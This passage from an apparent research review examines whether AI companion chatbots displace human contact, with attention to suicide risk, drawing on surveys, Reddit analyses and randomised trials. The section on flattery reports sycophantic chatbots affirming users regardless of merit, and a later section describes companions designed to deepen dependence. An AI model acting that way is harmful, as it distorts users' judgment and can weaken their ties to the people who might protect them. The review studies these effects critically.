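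Signs of loneliness barely changed among Replika users but fell in all three matched groups. Replika may have kept its users from becoming less lonely, or the matching may have produced the gap. To match Replika users, the researchers had to pick people whose earlier posts were unusually lonely, and some of those people were probably having a bad year and later recovered. If more of the Replika users were persistently lonely, they would have recovered less, with or without an AI. The researchers checked that the groups had moved in parallel before the starting date, which makes the matching explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

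The Reddit data offer only a hint about contact with other people. Yuan and colleagues measured how often people replied to others relative to how often they started their own posts. This ratio fell among Replika users compared with both groups who posted about AI assistants, but not compared with people who did neither. Replies to strangers on Reddit are also a poor guide to whether someone stays in touch with their family.

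The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users. A widower whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out used a chatbot character that resembled her to work out what to say. A young woman who was married or had a partner said she no longer saw the need for friends. "I feel like Replika is enough for me," she said. She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up in bed, chatting to it. A man said that his AI companion had told him to seek out more people, but that there was no one. Another user's family and friends had noticed his chatbot use and complained that it was too much.

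Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that an always-available companion makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that over time "people stop reaching out". The young woman's account fits this well. But the researchers found their interviewees mostly through online groups for companion users, where enthusiasts gather, so the interviews can show how withdrawal happens but not how often. The university says the findings give no definitive answer on whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

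### What these designs can establish about lost contact

Folk and Dunn followed people over time, so they could show that feeling disconnected tends to come before chatbot use, which a single survey could not have shown. None of the three teams can show whether changes in human contact come before or after chatbot use, because none measured contact at both points. These studies' evidence for the second premise is therefore an association at one point in time, some changes in what people write, and a few personal accounts. This evidence makes it somewhat more likely that displacement occurs, and suggests that any average loss of contact is modest.

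Asking about time with other people in every survey would be an easy improvement. It would also let researchers test for displacement among people who quit, because if chatbots displace human contact, some of that contact should return when people stop using them. The 108 people in the Character.AI study who had stopped could have provided such a test if the researchers had known how much time they had spent with other people before. Even then, something else might explain both changes. For example, a woman might quit because she has met someone and now spends her evenings out. Only an experiment that randomly assigns who uses a chatbot can rule this out.

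Zhang and colleagues raise another possibility that all of these designs would miss. When a user turns from a friend to a chatbot, the friend loses company too. In the invented case of the two sisters, the woman with suicidal thoughts is the one who took up a chatbot. If her sister had started spending her evenings with an AI instead, the nightly calls would still have stopped, but the woman at risk would appear in every study as someone who does not use AI companions.

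## Experiments that give people an AI or take it away

Unlike the surveys, randomised experiments can show whether chatbots change people's social lives. Most teams have given people a chatbot and watched what changed. One team instead paid daily ChatGPT users to stop. This November 2026 experiment is the most direct test so far of whether AI reduces human contact, and its results seem at first to contradict most of the others.

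### Relief within minutes

The best evidence for AI companions concerns how people feel right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who chatted with an AI companion, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who chatted with another participant. It barely changed among people who watched YouTube, and rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

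The comparison with a human is fairly weak. The human was a stranger from the same website, and with only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing question about the survey, although the results held when they put those people back.

The team ran a larger experiment with 1,381 people to find out what makes a chatbot reduce loneliness. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1, and a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion didn't lower it at all. People felt more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), and this accounted for most of the companion's advantage.

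To see whether the relief lasts, the team had people chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness. The chats lowered loneliness every day, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. After chatting, people were less lonely than the control group, although on three of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance. Dropout was higher in the chatbot group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

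The relief does not seem to have built up, as the gap between the groups did not widen over the week. The control group's loneliness scores averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5, while the chatbot group's scores before each chat averaged 36.6 across the week. This is a rough comparison, but people who had talked to the companion the day before seem to have been about as lonely before their next conversation as people who had never used it. The researchers did not measure how much time anyone spent with other people.

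### A chatbot or another student

Many new university students are at risk of loneliness because they have just left their friends and family. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and asked follow-up questions.

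Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended the two weeks about as lonely as those who wrote a sentence a day, although Sam did ease negative moods more than the journal did, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Li described Sam as "a digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

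The researchers had an AI model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored as more empathetic than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain Sam's failure. The students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. That fits the interpersonal theory of suicide, in which belonging requires care in both directions, but the researchers did not vary how much support students could give, so Li's explanation remains a guess.

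*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, suggests two reasons why a chatbot helped in the earlier experiments but not here. The paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that Sam did have a memory, which leaves only the in-person meeting. The timing of the measurements is probably a bigger reason. De Freitas's team asked people how lonely they felt right after a chat, while Li's team compared loneliness before the study with loneliness on day 15. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot.

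The chat rooms stayed open for a week after the two weeks ended. A third of the student pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of those who had the journal. About a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). A fellow student can invite someone to a game night, and a friend made this way might notice that something is wrong.

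This experiment isn't evidence that chatbots displace people, because Sam didn't replace any student's friends. But it gives some idea of what a person loses when a chatbot replaces a conversation with another person, even a near-stranger. The loss might be smaller for people who have nobody to text. Petrova notes that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks AI companions could still help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

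*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older adults who lived alone with chronic pain and talked to a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell in the group with the more elaborate routine. But both groups used the assistant, so the study can't show how participants would have fared without one.

### Several weeks of daily use

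*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their social engagement with people, including family and friends, from 0 to 5.

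Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Both coefficients were −0.02, which is tiny whether the unit is scale points or standard deviations. More importantly, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of a holiday or a change of season, as they acknowledged.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), after controlling for their initial levels of both. This result drew more attention, but participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial, like a survey, can't show whether longer use caused the differences.

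The random comparisons are more trustworthy, but they compare kinds of chatbot use. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who discussed anything they liked, and people who spoke ended slightly less lonely than those who typed. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the assignment itself had changed. People given a voice chatbot talked for longer, so they are no longer comparable with typists who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. In one analysis, personal conversations went with less socialising among people who had socialised little to begin with, which is a worrying pattern but only one result among many.

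Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Chatting with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, relationships or social health (a score covering things like belonging to a community and enjoying time with others).

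This result rules out little more than a large average effect in either direction. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial would be more sensitive if people's earlier scores closely predicted their later ones, but even then it would often miss a difference below about 0.25.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike said that it had affected their social lives more, and people who wanted connection more were more likely to see it as humanlike. But the measure did not record whether the effect was good or bad, so a man who thought Replika had helped him talk to his wife would score the same as one who thought it had distanced him from her.

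In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions. These ranged from cold and formal to warm, humorous and strongly encouraging a relationship with the user. The team then had each of 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

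The warmer versions were more engaging at first, but their advantage shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. They also improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit faded too. Meanwhile, people with the warmer versions grew more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern.

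The AI's warmth made little or no difference to how people were doing in the rest of their lives. The difference in social health between the warm and cold versions was 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10), and the difference in emotional health was zero. The intervals are narrow, so if warmth has an average effect over four weeks, it is small. But everyone talked to some AI, and the only comparison with people who didn't do so regularly was with a separate group who had a single conversation. The researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

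The measure of social health has a subtler problem. It combined loneliness with the Lubben scale, a short questionnaire that asks how many relatives and friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month, can confide in and could call on for help. If the two sisters in the invented case went from nightly calls to Sunday calls, the monthly count wouldn't change, and the other answers might not change for a long time. So a trial can find no change on a scale like this even when people are speaking to each other much less.

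These trials also changed how people felt about AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, 2025), a five-week exploratory study of 149 people, found that those encouraged to use AI socially grew more attached to it and more comfortable asking it for personal help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on 28 days of ChatGPT use, reports that talking to AI shifted preferences about whom to turn to, even among people who had not chosen it for support. People may change whom they say they would turn to before they change whom they actually turn to, but these trials were too short to show this.

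### Flattery and the effort of being understood

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic: they affirm what users say whether or not it deserves affirming. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people on how this affects close relationships.

In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either a flattering AI or a neutral one. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 standard deviations). These effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each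 group, the one who had talked to the flattering AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The second finding matters more for displacement. Someone who feels they have discussed a problem enough has less reason to call anyone about it, and the friend they would have called never learns about it.

The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions at the end than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. But they did not spend significantly less time with other people (−0.03, p = 0.72).

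Over three weeks, flattery changed how people rated their social contact but not how much of it they had. People who enjoy their friends a little less may eventually see them less, or the dissatisfaction may have no further effect. The conversations were about situations where the person had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, and flattery is likely to differ most from neutral advice in those situations.

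Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were no stronger in people with weaker social networks, which is mildly reassuring. But when 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best.

### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered five surveys and filled in a short daily questionnaire about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent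 socialising.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the extra days without AI had no effect.

| | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
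| Interactions per day (daily questionnaires) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily questionnaires) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working (daily questionnaires) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The drop in loneliness is small, equivalent to one point on a questionnaire whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The rise in in-person interactions is larger, and close in size to the 0.17 shortfall in time with other people among the heavier Character.AI users in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The two figures measure different things in different users, but both link AI use to less contact with people, and the newer one comes from a randomized experiment.

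The overall difference in time spent socialising missed the usual threshold for significance, but the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day (p < 0.001). If the gap grew in a straight line around its average of 0.13, it would have been about zero on the first day and almost 0.3 by the fourteenth, so the average would understate where people ended up. We would expect this pattern if people take a few days to start arranging things with others, but it could also appear if the people who kept filling in daily questionnaires changed over the two weeks. The trend is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

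When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of the responses described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. In 7.7%, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. That is about 20 people if everyone who finished the study answered. In 18.8%, people said they had sought more interaction in general, and some mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversation.

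When people went without ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those whose accounts were older, but the fall didn't depend on how many minutes they usually spent on AI each day. If AI made people lonelier simply by using up their time, heavier users should have benefited more from stopping. The results fit better with the idea that people gradually get out of the habit of asking each other for things. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

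### How far the deactivation result can be trusted

Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of the participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So this was not an experiment on AI companionship, and people who confide in a chatbot every night might respond differently. Without the chatbot, they might have more contact with people, if it had been taking the place of a friend, or they might have no friend to turn to and only lose a source of comfort.

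The result is more relevant to unplanned protection than it looks, though, because asking a mother for a recipe is the same sort of contact as ringing a brother about the car. The experiment seems to have restored some of this contact, which a study of companion apps alone would have missed.

Payment is a second worry. Participants in the two-week group got an $80 bonus if they complied, while those in the one-day group got $5.71. People who accept $40 a week to give up AI may be less attached to it than people who wouldn't, so the study probably missed some of the most dependent users. Participants also knew they were being paid to give up AI, so they might have expected to feel more connected, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and answered accordingly. The one-day abstention in the comparison group was partly meant to reduce this problem. The two-week group also did not report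 better moods or greater well-being, which is some evidence that they weren't generally trying to please the researchers.

The unequal dropout is more troubling. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey and 43 people did not, compared with 74% and 82 people in the one-day group, probably because the two-week group had more money at stake. If the 82 had ended up 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day participants who stayed, and the 43 were typical of their own group, counting everyone would eliminate the difference in loneliness. That is a large gap to assume, and if the people who left were lonelier than those who stayed, the true effect would be bigger than the published one. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for differences they had measured.

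Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group abstained fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The researchers kept people who did not fully abstain in their assigned groups, which is the right way to run the comparison but tends to understate the effect of complete abstention. The monitoring could also have missed someone using a different AI on their phone.

Chance may also have inflated the estimated effect on loneliness. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 but found one of 0.10, with a p-value not far below 0.05. When a real effect is smaller than a study was designed to detect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The researchers also changed their main statistical model after registering their plan, although they report that the planned kind of analysis gave similar estimates. I think the direction of the result is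 probably right, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size until someone repeats the study.

The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also reported using AI less, but the difference in recorded use was not significant among those who shared their account records. If AI use had crowded out company and people had gone back to it, we would expect some of the loneliness to return. Perhaps they kept up the habits and friendships they had revived. Or perhaps the result reflects who answered, since only 442 of the original 625 participants did.

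OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a grant but had no role in the design or analysis. The result is not one a chatbot company would want.

Zhao and colleagues did not select people for suicide risk or report on suicidal thoughts, so it is unknown whether anyone at risk took part, or whether such a person gained company or lost support during the two weeks. The average of 0.18 could include a few people whose contact with others rose a great deal and some who had no person or AI to talk to for the whole two weeks.

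### How comfort, no change and more contact can all be true

Different experiments seem to show that a chatbot relieves loneliness, that it has no effect, and that people are better off without it, but the same hypothetical user could produce all three results.

On the scale that De Freitas's team used, a standard deviation is a little under 30 points, so the drop in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations after deactivation would be about 3 points. The relief after a chat is about 6 points. Suppose a man's loneliness would average 37 if he had never taken up AI. After two years of daily use, he asks less of his brother and colleagues than he used to, and his loneliness averages 40. It drops to 34 when he chats each evening and is back at 40 by the next day.

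Suppose a man who already uses AI takes part in three experiments. In the first, his loneliness score falls 6 points after a chat, and the researcher correctly concludes that AI relieves loneliness. In the second, he gets a new companion app for three weeks. Because he was already using AI, he scores 40 both before and after, and the researcher finds no effect. In the third, the researcher takes AI away. The man starts ringing his brother about the car again, and his average score drifts down towards 37.

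The trials that gave people a chatbot were poorly suited to detecting slow effects. They added five to fifteen minutes of chatbot use a day, which could easily have replaced television or scrolling rather than time with people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, about half the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. A 3-point rise would have been too small for Guingrich and Graziano's trial to detect, even if it had happened within three weeks.

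A simpler explanation is that payment and dropout partly produced the deactivation result, and that ordinary AI use has no effect on how much people see each other. The other trials can't rule this out, but they aren't strong evidence for it either, because hardly any of them tracked the time people spent with others. The three-week flattery experiment did, but it compared one kind of AI with another. Several experiments measured loneliness, and their results agree fairly well once we account for when researchers measured it. The evidence on how taking AI away affects human contact comes from one two-week experiment, whose participants mostly used AI for practical purposes.

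## Whether people at risk are affected differently

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, and those users gained a little human contact on average. For people at risk of suicide, the effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. There are two opposing predictions for people with few social ties, who make up part of this group.

One view is that people at risk gain most from a chatbot because they have little human contact to lose. A man who spends every evening alone can't see fewer people in the evenings, so he can take comfort from a chatbot then without losing company. The same reasoning applies to a crisis at four in the morning, when no one else may be available. The University of Macau's *UM research reveals that AI is unlikely to be a long term* reports that Christian Montag and two fellow researchers doubt that AI can cure loneliness but see great potential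 for it to support people in a crisis when no human can step in. They add that developers would first have to make it safer.

The other prediction is that people with few ties lose most, because each remaining tie matters more. Suppose that everyone a person sees regularly has a 20% chance of noticing a crisis in time, independently of the others. With eight such people, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and losing one lowers it by 4 percentage points, to 79%. With two, the chance is 36%, and losing one lowers it by 16 points, to 20%.

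The decline in protection depends on how often people lose contacts as well as how much protection each loss removes. In this example, the well-connected person would have to lose contacts about four times as often as the isolated one for their protection to fall equally. Someone with no regular contacts has none to lose, though a chatbot might still keep them from finding any. The predictions therefore differ mainly for people with one to three regular contacts.

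Having few ties is also different from having suicidal thoughts, and most studies measure only one of them.

### Character.AI users with few close ties

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The survey, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, came from the same Stanford group as the year-long study of Character.AI users described earlier. The researchers asked participants how many people they were close to, why they used chatbots and how readily they confided in them. A fifth of the participants (237) also donated their chats, 4,664 sessions in all.

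People with smaller networks did not use chatbots more intensively. They were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using them, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size, compared with an average of 12%. They also confided in chatbots slightly more (0.10 standard deviations). Network size and the other personal characteristics in these models explained only about 3% of the variation in each of these two outcomes, so many people with few friends use Character.AI for fun, and many people with large networks confide in it.

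People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being (interval 0.25 to 0.70) than other equally intensive users. The gap was larger among people more willing to confide. In a model that allowed for this, it was 0.28 points at average willingness to confide and 0.66 points at one standard deviation above average, and it disappeared at one standard deviation below. But when the researchers identified companionship users from how participants described their chatbots, which put about half the sample in that group, the gap varied much less with willingness to confide, and that variation could have been due to chance.

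The researchers' direct test gives little support to the idea that confiding in chatbots harms isolated people in particular. Stanford HAI comes close to that claim when it reports that intense use among people with smaller networks was associated with poor well-being, most strongly when they wanted companionship. If isolated people were harmed most, the well-being gap between companionship users and everyone else should be wider among people with few ties. The gap was 0.29 points for people one standard deviation below average in network size and 0.15 for people one standard deviation above, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that any such difference is too small to matter. That may be too strong, since the data are also compatible with a gap of half a point for people with few ties, or with almost none.

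The link between well-being and overall intensity of use, for any purpose, did clearly depend on network size. The table shows well-being scores relative to an average user, calculated from the published coefficients. "Few" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "many" and "heavy" mean one standard deviation above.

| | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 |
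| Many close ties | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues use these numbers to compare people with many ties to people with few. Having many ties is associated with a gain of 1.24 points among light users but only 0.80 among heavy users, as we would expect if chatbots weaken the benefit of having friends. The same numbers can also be used to compare heavy users with light users. Heavy use is associated with a gain of 0.72 points for people with few ties and 0.28 for people with many, as we would expect if isolated people gain most from chatbots. Both comparisons describe the same interaction, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. The intensity score also partly reflects pride in using chatbots, so it may measure enthusiasm as well as time. And, as the researchers acknowledge, unhappy people may seek out a companion and confide in it because they are unhappy.

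The donated chats contain more direct evidence about people at risk. Among the conversations in which users disclosed most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. AI models classified the conversations, and because the site was built for role-play, some of the suicidal thoughts may have been a character's rather than the user's. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and users who donated their chats may differ from other users. Still, the figures make it likely that some users of companion apps are at risk and confide in the chatbot about it.

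### Suicidal thoughts and heavy use

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. The invitation did not mention AI, so it probably did not attract an unusual number of AI enthusiasts. About 18% of respondents had thought about killing themselves at least "sometimes" in the past year. About 35% used AI to deal with mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week. The researchers classed 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users, meaning they used AI this way every day, or for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days.

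People with suicidal ideation were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health (odds ratio 1.03), but they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (interval 1.49 to 3.95). The analysis adjusted for symptoms of depression and anxiety, among other factors. Ignoring those adjustments, an odds ratio of 2.42 would mean that about 10% of people with suicidal ideation were heavy users, compared with 4.5% of everyone else. Studies of typical users therefore provide little evidence about heavy use, which is more common among people with suicidal ideation, although most of them were not heavy users.

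Having no friend to confide in did not clearly predict whether people used chatbots at all (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.07) or used them heavily (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.64 to 1.97). This does not fit well with the idea that isolation drives people to chatbots, but the question covered only friends, and a person without close friends may confide in a relative.

The researchers also asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had seen one more or less often since they started using AI for this purpose.

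| | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| With suicidal ideation | 120 | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Without suicidal ideation | 391 | 27.9% | 58.3% | 13.8% |
| With no friend to confide in | 66 | 36.4% | 59.1% | 4.5% |
| With friends to confide in | 445 | 27.2% | 57.1% | 15.7% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
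| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |
| Now in treatment | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In treatment only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |

The last two rows are evidence against reading the 28.4% as a sign that AI is replacing therapists. Two thirds of these people were no longer in treatment, and someone who finished a course of therapy before discovering ChatGPT could truthfully answer "less often". Those still in treatment were more likely to report an increase than a decrease. Half of the heavy users reported fewer visits, but losing a therapist might lead someone to use AI more heavily. The researchers treat all these answers as perceived changes because they had no record of actual visits.

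People with suicidal ideation reported nearly the same changes as people without it, so the survey provides no evidence that they were more likely to drop professional care. People with no friend to confide in look worse off. Of the 66 in this group, 24 saw professionals less often and only 3 more often. This fits the prediction that isolated people lose the most, but the group is so small that a few different answers would change the result.

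The survey is mostly reassuring about the contact that makes up the incidental safety net. Asked to pick up to three sources of help with a mental health concern, 1,078 people chose family, 1,046 chose friends, 343 chose general AI tools and 111 chose mental health chatbots. Ueda and colleagues report that the vast majority would turn first to family or friends. Even heavy users, who rated AI and professionals about equally for ordinary concerns, rated professionals higher for suicidal thoughts. But 13% of respondents said they turned to nobody, and the researchers did not report the choices of people with suicidal ideation separately. They also did not ask whether anyone had called their family less since starting to use AI.

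### Students who credited Replika with stopping suicidal thoughts

The most hopeful evidence about people at risk comes from a 2024 Stanford study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, which covered 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. About 90% were lonely, and 30 students (3%) said without prompting that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). More students said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people than said it had displaced them.

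Because nobody had asked about suicidal thoughts stopping, the 30 students were probably not just agreeing with the researchers, and others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. Their accounts are good reason to think that a chatbot sometimes helps a suicidal person through a difficult period. They can't show how often, because the sample left out students who gave up Replika within a month. If Replika eased suicidal thoughts in 40 of 2,000 students and worsened them in another 40, who all quit within a month, a survey of longer-term users would find 40 successes and no failures.

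The students also had to judge what would have happened without Replika, which they couldn't observe. Suicidal crises often pass, so a student whose thoughts stopped during a conversation with Replika might otherwise have rung a friend, or felt better by morning anyway. The same difficulty affects the answers about friendship, because a student can easily remember that Replika encouraged her to join a club but is less likely to notice that she now rings home every ten days instead of every week.

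SmarterArticles counts the 30 students as evidence of substitution because the chatbot was doing something for them that no human in their lives was doing. But if no one was doing it, the chatbot did not displace any human contact. Accounts like theirs support the prediction that people with few ties have little human contact to lose, provided no one would have stepped in later.

In later research on Replika, however, Yuan and colleagues found that signs of suicidal ideation became more common in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of matched users. Both findings could be right, because a chatbot could relieve 3% of its users and leave a larger number worse off. The studies also covered different people, and neither team gave users a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts before and after they started using Replika, which would be the obvious way to measure its effect.

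### The argument that AI companions deepen inequality

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, presents a framework built on existing research, with no new trial. (Zhang Renwen had also worked on the Reddit study.) According to SmarterArticles, the researchers argue that people with strong families and friendships tend to use a companion as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or to cope with stress until a friend is free. People who are lonely or can't get mental health care are more likely to use it as a substitute, so they get less practice with people and gradually lose social skills, which the researchers call social deskilling. They argue that this widens the gap between the two groups.

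The researchers borrow from safety science the idea that harm happens when weak points in several layers of protection line up. An isolated person may lack friends, a therapist and a well-designed app all at once. The researchers regard governance as the most urgent gap, because most countries treat AI companions as ordinary consumer apps. They recommend limits on emotionally manipulative features, mandatory crisis procedures, and support for real-world contact.

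Muldoon and Parke (2025) give a reason why the market would not correct this by itself. In *Cruel companionship*, they describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which companies sell AI companions as a source of meaningful connection but design some of them to deepen dependence. If so, the loneliest customers may be among the most profitable, and companies have little reason to encourage them to spend time with friends.

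The evidence for these steps is uneven. Character.AI users with smaller social networks used it more for companionship, but the difference was small, and in the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people without a confidant were no more likely to use AI for support. Social deskilling is plausible, and the flattery experiments found that people came to expect talking to friends to take more effort, but this does not show that they had become worse at it. The best precedent for a widening gap is the Carnegie Mellon finding that internet use was associated with less loneliness in extraverts and more in introverts.

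Practice with a chatbot may instead build social skills. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists among the reasons people turn to companions that a chatbot can serve as "training wheels" for dealing with people, and that vulnerable groups can easily get access to one. But little of this practice may carry over to people, because they interrupt and take offence and the chatbot never does.

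AI companions can also widen inequality without harming anyone. If a companion improves a well-connected woman's life by three points on some scale and an isolated man's by one, inequality has grown but both are better off. For suicide risk, the relevant comparison is between the isolated man with the companion and the same man without it. The inequality argument supports the worry about displacement only if the companion leaves him worse off, which is the part of the argument that depends most on social deskilling.

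### People at risk in the experiments

None of the randomised experiments in the previous section recruited people because they were having suicidal thoughts, and the trial by OpenAI and MIT was limited to adults. Fang, one of that trial's researchers, told AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that she would like to study vulnerable people more closely in a follow-up, and suggested screening participants beforehand for severe loneliness. Chatbots are studied separately as a treatment, and Ueda and colleagues cite studies suggesting that conversational agents can reduce distress, including suicidal ideation. Even if patients' symptoms fell, they might have seen less of other people.

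The general experiments probably included too few people at risk to analyse separately. At the American rate of one in twenty, about 31 of the 625 people in the deactivation experiment would have seriously considered suicide that year, or 15 or 16 in each group. A comparison that small would usually miss any difference below about 0.7 standard deviations, and the effect on in-person interactions was 0.18 standard deviations. Even at the 18% rate in Ueda and colleagues' sample, the comparison would usually miss any difference below about 0.37.

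A simple comparison would need about 970 people at risk to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 among them. Showing that they respond differently from other people would take far more participants. If the effect were 0.18 in other users and 0.36 in people at risk, researchers would need about 3,900 participants, half of them at risk, for the same chance of detecting the difference.

Such a trial would also be hard to justify to an ethics committee. Giving a suicidal person an AI companion could expose them to bad replies, and taking one away could remove the only thing they talk to at night. Researchers would have to check on participants often and respond when someone was in danger. Those checks are themselves human contact, so they might partly replace the protection whose loss the trial was meant to measure.

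## Telling a chatbot instead of a person

If AI companions do displace protective contact, the loss could matter most when it prevents someone from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Friends and relatives sometimes notice that a person has changed, but they can mostly act only on what they know. A ten-minute conversation in which a man would have told his brother he was thinking about suicide may matter more than all their other conversations that year, yet losing it would barely change a study's count of hours spent with other people.

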